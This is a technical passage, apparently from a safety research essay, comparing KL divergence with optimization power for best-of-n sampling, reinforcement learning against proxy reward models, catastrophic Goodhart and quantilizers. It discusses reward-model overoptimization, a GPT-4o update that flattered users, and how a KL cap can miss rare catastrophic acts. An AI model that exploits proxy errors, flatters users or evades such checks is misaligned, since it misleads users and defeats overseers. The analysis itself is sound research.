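The two measures agree exactly when there is a hard cutoff, as in Hilton and Gao's special case. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "rewind-and-repeat" for drawing from the base policy until an output reaches the cutoff. If a fraction w of base outputs reach it, the method needs 1/w draws on average and its KL is ln(1/w). With a continuous score, its mean optimization power is ln(1/w) + 1 nats and the base policy's is 1 nat, so the difference is exactly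 the KL. The paper also shows how to estimate the KL without knowing w. If the M-th draw is the first to reach the cutoff, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average.

Individual runs vary around these averages. For n = 1,000, nine runs in ten return an output with between 8.4 and 14.3 bits of optimization power.

The general ceiling derived earlier allows a much larger gap. At the KL of best-of-1,000, some policy could have a mean optimization power of about 9.1 nats, compared with 7.49 for best-of-n. Its outputs would include two kinds that best-of-1,000 almost never produces. About one in ten would be so extreme that the base policy matches it less than once in a billion draws, and 7% would fall in the bottom half of the base distribution.

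### Scores with few distinct outcomes

The KL formula assumes a continuous score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts that earlier papers treated the formula as exact in general, and that later proofs showed it is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues disprove equality with a fair coin, where heads scores higher than tails. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL can never exceed ln 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Recent papers such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) use the formula as a bound.

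To find the true value, suppose every outcome has a different score. Best-of-n returns a given outcome when all n draws score no higher than it and at least one draw is that outcome. This has probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the base probability of scoring no higher than the outcome and G is the base probability of scoring lower.

Beirami and colleagues give an example with five outcomes. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The values below come from their expression for the probabilities, and mean optimization power is calculated from the same probabilities.

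| n | Chance of returning the best outcome | Usual KL formula, nats | True KL, nats | Mean optimization power, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.62 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.91 | 1.82 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.21 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10.51 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

With a few dozen draws, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best outcome, which has a base probability of about one quarter. The true KL then levels off near ln 4 (1.39 nats). It rises substantially only as n approaches 10,000, when the best outcome becomes likely to appear among the draws. Once that outcome is nearly certain to appear, KL levels off again at ln 10,000 (9.21 nats).

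The formula fails here, but the two measures still stay within 0.7 nats of each other throughout the table. The harmonic sum also fails, giving 7.49 nats for n = 1,000 when the actual mean is 2.13. The baseline is different too, since random draws average 0.59 nats in this example instead of 1. Subtracting this baseline leaves a mean power of 0.87 nats at n = 100, noticeably below the KL of 1.41.

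Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if all scores differ and no output has a base probability above δ. For n = 100, the error is below 0.1 nats if no output is more likely than one in 200,000. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. In a test with Google's language model Gemma 9B, the formula already noticeably overestimated the KL at about 20 draws for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which the model has only a few likely answers.

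Mroueh proves equality only when the distribution of scores is continuous, so it may not hold when the scorer is coarse, even if the answers are long. A classifier that labels each output safe or unsafe gives only two scores, however many different texts it labels. With two labels and ties broken at random, the true KL is the binary KL between the old and new unsafe rates.

The divergence also depends on more than n if the selection uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, favoring higher scores by an adjustable amount. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) finds that the divergence this method approaches for large n depends strongly on which outputs have high reward, and stays relatively small when the base policy already tends to produce them.

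### One rare unsafe output

Suppose the best outcome in the five-outcome example is the only unsafe one, and a red team (testers who try to elicit unsafe behavior) uses best-of-1,000 to look for it. The procedure returns the unsafe outcome less than one time in ten, yet the team could use the formula to report 8.5 bits of optimization toward it. The true KL is 2.6 bits, and most of that comes from selecting the highest-ranked safe outcome. The binary KL, which counts only the change in the unsafe rate, is 0.81 bits.

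The formula therefore describes how far n draws could have moved the policy if there had always been something better to find. Describing what happened to a rare behavior requires its base rate. If the base policy is unsafe with probability a, at least one of n draws is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, so best-of-n cannot be unsafe more often than that, whatever the scorer rewards.

This limit is much tighter than the one from KL alone. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a policy with a KL of 5.91 nats could be unsafe up to 71% of the time. Best-of-1,000 has at most that KL, but with only 1,000 draws its unsafe rate can be at most 9.5%. This is because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, while a cap on KL limits only an average and allows much larger factors for particular outputs.

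The true KL is also hard to measure from samples here. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and the base probability of the returned output. In the five-outcome example with n = 1,000, it gives 5.91 nats when the search returns the rare output and 1.39 nats when it doesn't. The estimates average 1.82 nats, the true value, but about nine runs in ten give the lower figure. A team that ran the search once would probably see no sign of the rare output in its estimate.

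### Win rate against KL divergence

With a continuous score, win rate equals one minus the average of U. The smallest of n uniform values averages 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the base policy. Beirami and colleagues explain this by imagining n + 1 draws from the base policy, with n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that best-of-n wins are n to 1. Ties lower the win rate. In the coin example, it approaches only 75% as n grows, because both policies return heads in about half of comparisons and a tie counts as half a win.

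Win rate is a poor measure of strong selection because it quickly approaches 100%. It is 80% for n = 4, 99.9% for n = 1,000 and 99.998% for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, while KL and mean optimization power each rise by 4.1 nats. Because optimization power uses the logarithm of U, it distinguishes a one-in-a-thousand result from a one-in-a-million result far better than an average of U does.

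For weaker selection, best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL. Gui and colleagues compared it with the optimal policy at the same KL and found that the win rates differed most at n = 2, by less than one percentage point. Best-of-3 wins 75% of comparisons with a KL of 0.62 bits, close to the minimum of 0.59 for that win rate, while rewind-and-repeat needs a full bit. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves plotting win rate against the KL formula can only understate best-of-n's efficiency, because the true KL is never higher than the formula's value.

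Gui and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters to imitate best-of-n, so that it would need only one draw per prompt. The tuned model reached high win rates with little change in the length of its answers. Some models trained by other methods on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reached comparable win rates, but the average length of their answers nearly doubled.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) explains why these results don't depend on the particular model. It replaces an answer's reward with its calibrated reward, the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counted as half. Rescaling the reward without changing the order of the answers leaves this number unchanged. For a continuous score, it equals 1 − U, so it is uniformly distributed under every base policy and every reward model. A method that reweights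 answers only by calibrated reward therefore has the same KL, win rate and mean optimization power for every model.

Raw reward scores don't have this property. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied by prompt, so a score that is exceptional for one prompt may be ordinary for another. To calibrate the scores, they ranked answers against 100 samples from the base policy. That was enough for training, but it would be too few to measure strong selection, because an answer that beats all 100 could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

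The paper's main finding is that the training objective with the best ordinary win rate is not the best one if users will apply best-of-4 to the trained model, or if an attacker will keep the worst of four answers. Giving more weight to the lowest-ranked answers works better against an attacker, because a model whose answers rank high on average can still produce some bad ones that an attacker will find by sampling repeatedly. In a test on harmlessness, this weighting raised the win rate under worst-of-n selection by up to 5% over the best existing method.

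### Why best-of-n is so favorable, and what the agreement requires

Best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on the output's rank, so outputs of equal rank keep their relative probabilities. The factor rises with rank, so the policy never shifts toward lower-ranked outputs or concentrates on middle-ranked ones, as it did in the earlier example with three outcomes. Because the factor cannot exceed n, a few extraordinary outputs cannot raise mean optimization power far above KL. Rewind-and-repeat has the same advantages, but best-of-n is the usual choice. Among the common ways of optimizing a language model, best-of-n offers the strongest case for using the two measures interchangeably.

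All of this assumes that optimization power is measured with the same ordering the scorer uses. If outputs are ordered by harm instead, the two measures can differ widely. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.91 nats whatever the scorer rewards, but its mean optimization power toward harm is 7.49 nats if the scorer ranks the most harmful outputs highest, 0.001 nats if it ranks the least harmful highest, and 1 nat if its scores are unrelated to harm.

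Most scorers fall between these extremes, and the value of best-of-n depends critically on their quality, according to *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a scorer by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two answers from the base policy is better. They prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well on win rate as any method that works by sampling and scoring. If n is too large, however, best-of-n can still exploit the scorer's mistakes.

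A small scoring error can make the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose a scorer ranks every output correctly except the worst one, which it puts at the top, and that this output has a base probability of one in 10,000. The scorer misjudges only about 0.02% of random pairs. As the number of draws increases from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance that best-of-n returns the bad output rises from 9.5% to 63%. Mean optimization power in the true ordering falls from about 6.8 to 3.6 nats, while KL divergence rises from 5.9 to 8.2 nats. The win rate in the true ordering falls from about 90% to 37%, so with 10,000 draws the selected answers are usually worse than unselected ones.

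## Reinforcement learning against a reward model: equal divergence, unequal selection

Best-of-n sampling selects among a model's outputs without changing the model, while reinforcement learning changes the model in ways that can depend on much more than how the outputs rank. KL divergence and optimization power therefore need not be close under reinforcement learning. The first careful comparison of the two methods found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base policy for the same improvement.

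### One gold reward model and many proxies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes that comparison. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how real quality changes when training pushes up an imperfect score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers by which one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and used each smaller model's score as a proxy reward.

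In most experiments the base policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The team optimized it against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in many small updates. For best-of-n sampling they used n up to 60,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats of KL divergence. In all but one set of PPO runs, they did not penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy.

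Under both methods the gold reward first rose and later fell as the optimization continued. With d as the square root of KL(q||p), and the base policy's average reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy and its training data. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the decline starts later. The second formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

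Each curve returns to zero at a fixed multiple of the KL at its peak, whatever the constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The table scales each curve to its own peak.

| KL relative to the KL at the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
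|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to achieve a given gain, and much more to reach the peak after which the gains reversed. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert estimates from the paper's plots that the difference is roughly tenfold. Since the best-of-n experiment ended at about 10 nats, this would mean that the reinforcement learning runs extended to around 100. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁴ draws per prompt to diverge that far.

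Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done. In an online post announcing the results, Leo Gao wrote that KL is "not a reliable measure of optimization power" across methods.

### Why reinforcement learning moves further

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so its KL from the base policy cannot exceed ln n. PPO has no such limit because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL from the base policy grew roughly as the square of the number of updates.

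The square arises because KL behaves like a squared distance when changes are small, which is also why the fitted curves use d, the square root of KL. Suppose ten rounds of training each move the policy 1 nat from its previous position, all in the same direction. If the distances add, the policy ends up at d = 10, which is 100 nats from the base, not 10. PPO discourages large changes from a recent policy, which slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near its starting point.

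However, KL growth with the square of the number of updates doesn't by itself make training inefficient. If rewards are normally distributed, the policies with the highest expected reward for their KL also have a reward gain proportional to d. An ideal training run could follow these policies in steady steps, and its KL would grow just as quickly. The inefficiency must therefore come from movement that adds distance without adding reward.

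One plausible source of the extra divergence is that training estimates each update from a limited batch of answers. Another is that all answers depend on the same network weights, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Best-of-n avoids both problems because it reweights answers only by their rank.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty reduced this excess only for the proxy reward. Policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Two policies could therefore have the same KL and gold reward even though one had been selected more strongly on the proxy. A reader of the announcement found the lack of gold improvement surprising, and leogao guessed that the penalized runs needed many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps had odd effects.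 He also cautioned that the result seemed sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments also found that reward per nat depends on the penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Stronger penalties let the model reach the same training reward at a lower KL. The runs with the least reward per nat computed the penalty with a faulty method, which did not restrain the policy at all.

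Changing the algorithm may matter less. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm on summarization and dialogue datasets. The two algorithms produced very similar curves of reward against KL when the penalty strength was varied, and the paper attributes most of the remaining differences to noise.

### From scores to optimization power

The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. At first, reinforcement learning still needs a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n does to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore suggests proxy reward as another measure of the amount of optimization, since both methods directly increase it.

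Optimization power depends on how this score ranks among the base policy's scores. The paper's plot cuts off the reinforcement learning curves at a proxy reward of 1.6 for readability. To illustrate, if the base policy's proxy rewards were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a reward of 1.6 would be in the top 5.5%, so its optimization power would be −log₂ 0.055, or 4.2 bits.

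Under the same assumption, the best of 11 draws has an average reward of about 1.6 and a KL from the base of 1.5 nats, or 2.1 bits. A reinforcement learning policy that needed ten times as much KL to reach the same average would have a KL of about 21 bits. An answer with a reward of 1.6 has 4.2 bits of optimization power whichever policy produced it.

These 4.2 bits measure selection by proxy reward, and some of that selection favors the proxy's errors. The paper works through a case in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the gain in proxy reward divides between gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, an answer 1.6 standard deviations above the proxy's mean is on average only 1.13 standard deviations above the gold mean. That gold reward is in the top 13% of the base distribution, or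 about 3 bits.

In this simple case, more selection on the proxy always increases gold reward, though by less than it increases proxy reward. In the experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Errors with heavier tails can behave very differently. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. KL and optimization power toward the proxy then both rise while the answers get worse.

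### An opening phrase that adds 20 bits

A policy can also diverge far from the base policy without becoming any more or less safe. Suppose the base policy begins one in 2²⁰ answers (about one in a million) with a particular phrase. Training makes the policy begin every answer with that phrase, but doesn't change the relative frequencies of the answers that already began with it. Each of these answers is now 2²⁰ times as likely as before, so KL(q||p) is 20 bits.

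If the phrase was unrelated to harm under the base policy, mean optimization power toward harm does not rise, and all 20 bits of KL are drift among equally ranked answers, as in the earlier example of a model trained to reply in French. A policy that uses the phrase in only half of its answers is still 9 bits from the base.

Lambert lists "Certainly!" among the stock phrases typical of early, over-optimized chat models. If a reward model favors such a phrase, training against that model raises both KL and optimization power toward the proxy reward, but may not change optimization power toward harm.

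The result is different when the phrase is correlated with harmful answers. Suppose the base policy's unsafe rate is one in 1,000 overall, but half of its answers that begin with the phrase are unsafe. If the trained policy begins every answer with the phrase, the unsafe rate rises to 50%. Mean optimization power toward harm is then about 5 bits, and the binary KL is about 4. Total KL is 20 bits in both this case and the harmless one, so it cannot distinguish them.

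Conversely, a serious change can produce only a small KL. If training raises the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 10% and changes nothing else, KL rises by only 0.21 bits. The harmless phrase raises it by nearly a hundred times as much.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes both points in general terms. The 2022 version states that some changes to a policy increase KL without raising either reward, and that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter behavior within a small KL budget. On the first point, the version published in 2023 says only that such changes "may exist". The phrase example supports the original wording if the phrase doesn't change either reward model's score.

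### How close current methods come to the best attainable reward

Neither best-of-n nor PPO necessarily achieves the most reward possible for a given amount of KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest expected reward possible at each level of KL.

The best policy is again a tilted distribution. If λ is the weight of the KL penalty, it is q(x) = p(x)e^(r(x)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives

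r(x) = λ ln(q(x)/p(x)) + λ ln Z.

Averaging the right-hand side under q gives λKL(q||p) + λ ln Z. Averaging it under p gives −λKL(p||q) + λ ln Z. The gain in expected reward is the difference between the two:

gain = λ[KL(q||p) + KL(p||q)].

This formula shows that the gain doesn't grow as the square root of KL for every distribution of rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far, though, in presenting it as disproving the earlier belief that the gain follows this square-root rule. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2KL), so the rule is exact.

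The limit can be estimated without training. The team drew 10,000 answers per prompt from the base policy and weighted each one in proportion to e^(r/λ). They calculated the average reward and the KL of the weighted sample for many values of λ. Using about 1,000 answers gave nearly the same curve over most of the range.

They compared this limit with best-of-n, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In the safety task, the base policy was Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts were written to elicit harmful answers, and safe answers received higher rewards. The other task was summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

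For each reinforcement learning algorithm, the team tried 13 combinations of settings on safety and 15 on summarization. The table shows the largest gain in any run within a KL divergence of about 9 nats from the base policy for safety and 8 for summarization.

| Method | Safety: reward gain (share of limit) | Summarization: reward gain (share of limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 2.764 | 0.387 |
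| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

The two PPO runs with the highest gains on summarization were very noisy, so the team used a steadier run in its main comparison. That run's gain was 0.187, or 48% of the limit. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every level of KL, while PPO and GRPO remained well below it throughout the tested range.

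The inefficiency found in 2022 therefore persists with newer models and a newer algorithm, though these results don't show a tenfold difference. If attainable reward grew as the square root of KL, the ideal policy would need about 59% of the maximum KL to match GRPO's gain on safety, and about 31% to match PPO's best gain on summarization. These conversions are rough because the real curves may not follow the square root and the runs may have reached their highest rewards before the end of the range.

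The 2026 comparison also covers a much smaller KL range than the earlier reinforcement learning runs. An estimate based on 10,000 answers cannot give a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, because the most extreme weighting puts all the weight on one answer. The safety comparison therefore stops near the largest KL this sample size allows, and doesn't show how much reward is attainable at 50 or 100 nats. Near the top of the range, small samples also tend to underestimate the attainable reward, so the true shortfall of PPO and GRPO could be somewhat larger.

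The experiment measured training toward safe answers. Training toward harmful answers would have a different limit, because the limit depends on how often the base policy produces answers with high scores. The limit also assumes that the reward being optimized is the reward that matters. When the reward model is wrong, an efficient method can exploit its errors efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an expression for the resulting loss in which the error appears as e^(error/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty can greatly magnify the effect of a given error.

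### The case for KL divergence

KL remains useful when the method and its settings stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted its best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula correctly predicted results up to 10 nats that had not yet been collected. Gold reward also peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A developer who repeats a familiar training procedure could therefore use KL to judge when further training is likely to do harm.

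This relationship may not hold if the training procedure changes. Developers sometimes collect new human judgments during training and use them to update the reward model. The paper calculates that, if distances add, dividing a run into k stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold reward. The policy is better at the same total KL, so a warning level calibrated on runs with a single reward model would be too strict.

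KL also has the advantage of requiring no ordering of outputs, since a reward model doesn't always provide a meaningful one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe training data in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A reward model can fit such data perfectly whether it scores all refusals far above the helpful answers or far below them. The optimization power of a refusal would then depend on which scoring the model learned, which the data doesn't determine. The KL between the two policies would be unaffected.

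KL also includes changes that nobody thought to rank. Lambert recounts that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later because its answers endorsed almost anything users told it. Offline tests had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Without a ranking of answers by sycophancy, nobody could have calculated optimization power toward it. KL would still have included the shift, along with every intended improvement, so a high value could only have prompted a closer look.

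When asked why the experiments used KL, leogao replied that earlier reinforcement learning work had used it and that it puts a hard constraint on how far a model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) can change. Strictly, KL limits only an average over outputs.

Even so, a low KL gives some protection against kinds of harm that nobody has defined, because it limits mean optimization power, as derived earlier. At a KL of 100 nats, however, the limit is about 106 nats, or 152 bits, which rules out very little. Inefficient training weakens this protection because it can push KL that high even when most of the change in the policy has nothing to do with harm.

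## Rare catastrophic acts: both averages stay near zero

KL divergence and mean optimization power are averages over a policy's outputs, so a very rare output barely affects either. This is a serious weakness when a single occurrence would be a disaster.

Suppose a policy's chance of committing a catastrophic act rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000 per task, and nothing else about the policy changes. The binary KL, the least divergence that could produce this rise, is

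0.0001 × log₂(0.0001/10⁻⁹) + 0.9999 × log₂(0.9999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.00166 − 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

If the ordering has only two ranks, with unsafe above safe, mean optimization power is 0.0001 × log₂(10⁹), or 0.0030 bits. The shifted policy's KL divergence from the base policy is the same as that of a policy that began to use some harmless word in 52.3% of its answers instead of 50%. Yet the shifted policy is 100,000 times as likely to commit the unsafe act. Over a million tasks, the base policy would probably never commit it, while the shifted policy would commit it about 100 times.

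A third measure, the log of the likelihood ratio, captures the shift toward a single event. The ratio is the event's probability under q divided by its probability under p, so here the measure is log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. The optimization power of the act itself is also large, at log₂(10⁹), or 29.9 bits. The difference of 13.3 bits is how improbable the act still is under the shifted policy.

The act's optimization power depends only on the base policy, so it is 29.9 bits whether the shifted policy commits the act once in 10,000 tasks or every time. It would be the same even if the base policy committed the act by chance. The log likelihood ratio measures the change in probability but not the absolute level of risk. A rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ also counts as 16.6 bits, while a rise from 50% to 100% counts as one bit. A developer would therefore need to report the ratio together with the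 new rate, and would first have to specify the event and estimate its tiny base probability.

Neither average is preferable here in its usual form. Treating a whole deployment as one outcome helps somewhat. Over a million tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophic act rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, and both measures come to about 10 bits. But in a deployment of 100 tasks, the binary KL is still only 0.15 bits.

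A cap on KL also gives little protection against such acts. A cap of one nat, a tenth of the KL of best-of-60,000 sampling, would let the chance of such an act rise from one in a billion to about 5.9%.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the same weakness can make the KL penalty ineffective in reinforcement learning. They write the proxy reward as the true utility of an output plus an error, and consider errors that are heavy-tailed under the base policy. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Financial returns are a common example, while normal distributions have light tails.

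Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. For every target average reward and every KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. One such policy raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t and keeps relative frequencies the same on each side of the threshold. Because those rewards all exceed t, the average rises by at least about c when t is large. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the base probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

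For example, suppose the reward under the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its average is 1.5. Each policy below raises the chance of exceeding its threshold t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL(q\|\|p), bits | Log likelihood ratio, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.22 | 23.3 |
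| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0004 | 43.2 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 15 | 0.0000006 | 63.1 |

Mean optimization power toward exceeding the threshold also falls, from 0.30 bits to under a millionth of a bit. The last policy matches the base policy on all but one output in 100 million.

The theorem carries over to language models because a policy can assign any probabilities to whole texts. Kwa and colleagues change each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Equally ranked texts therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the KL includes no drift among them.

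If true utility is light-tailed, a very small KL also means a very small change in average utility. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while utility stays no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimization fails to raise utility, which can happen without any disaster. But the first theorem also applies to the severity of harm. If severity is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can cause arbitrarily great average harm at a KL close to zero.

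Light tails can give the opposite result. Suppose utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit. As the KL penalty weakens, the utility of the optimal policy then grows without bound. That policy is again a tilted distribution. Because the reward is a sum, its exponential factor splits into one part for utility and one for error, and with independence the policy favors high utility just as strongly as it would if the error were absent. (The tails must be light enough for this policy to exist.)

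This result requires the error to be independent of utility. In a counterexample from the paper, utility has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then mostly selects large errors, so average utility approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of growing without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also study a hard cutoff on the proxy reward. If the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail than utility, average utility again returns to its base value as the cutoff rises, but KL and optimization power toward the proxy both grow without limit. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can therefore reach a large proxy reward with almost no KL, and it can also have a large KL without any improvement in average utility.

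### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

To find out whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for the random sequences and Starling's scores for Llama's sequences looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences were light-tailed.

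Samples of this size reveal little about one-in-a-billion events, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Such an exploit is far too improbable for its modest reward to produce catastrophic Goodhart. However, the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

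Even with heavy tails, training won't necessarily find the policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both increase, possibly along with utility. They consider a fixed cap on KL more dangerous. Under such a cap, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up KL for them by giving up some ordinary quality.

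Later papers have not settled how common heavy tails are. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 study as a case of heavy-tailed reward scores, although that study's tests mostly suggested otherwise. The 2026 paper's own experiments made rewards heavy-tailed artificially and attacked reward models with chosen tokens. They test remedies for heavy tails and don't show how often heavy tails arise.

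One of their transformations raises rewards to a power while preserving the order of the outputs. How heavy the tail is therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for the reward, and that scale doesn't affect optimization power.

Papers also define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the earlier sense, so the paper's results don't confirm catastrophic Goodhart. It does estimate the tail separately for each prompt, which the 2024 tests did not. This matters because pooling prompts could hide a few with unusually extreme scores.

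Bounding the reward prevents any policy from gaining an unlimited amount from rare outputs, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce new errors. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing past that limit.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Another remedy is to limit how much more likely any output can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her "quantilizer" ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent. This is the hard cutoff described earlier, so a quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution and has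 a KL of 3.3 bits.

Such a quantilizer could raise the chance of the catastrophic act from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million. Yet its KL is over 2,000 times that of the policy that commits the act once in 10,000 tasks. To reach that rate, a quantilizer would have to choose from the top 1/100,000 of the distribution.

The cap also limits harms that nobody has specified. If the costs missing from the utility function are never negative, the expected cost of using the top 10% is at most ten times that of the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. For any strategy, the entire hidden cost might lie on the action whose probability grew by the largest factor, so the worst-case cost is the base cost multiplied by that factor. A quantilizer has the highest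 expected utility for a given factor. Because this factor, the largest likelihood ratio, determines the worst case, it is a natural measure of risk when nobody knows which outputs are dangerous.

Carey also finds that the guarantee fails if an action can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. The base distribution may then look acceptable on average only because the benefits offset severe harm, and copying it is the only strategy with any guarantee.

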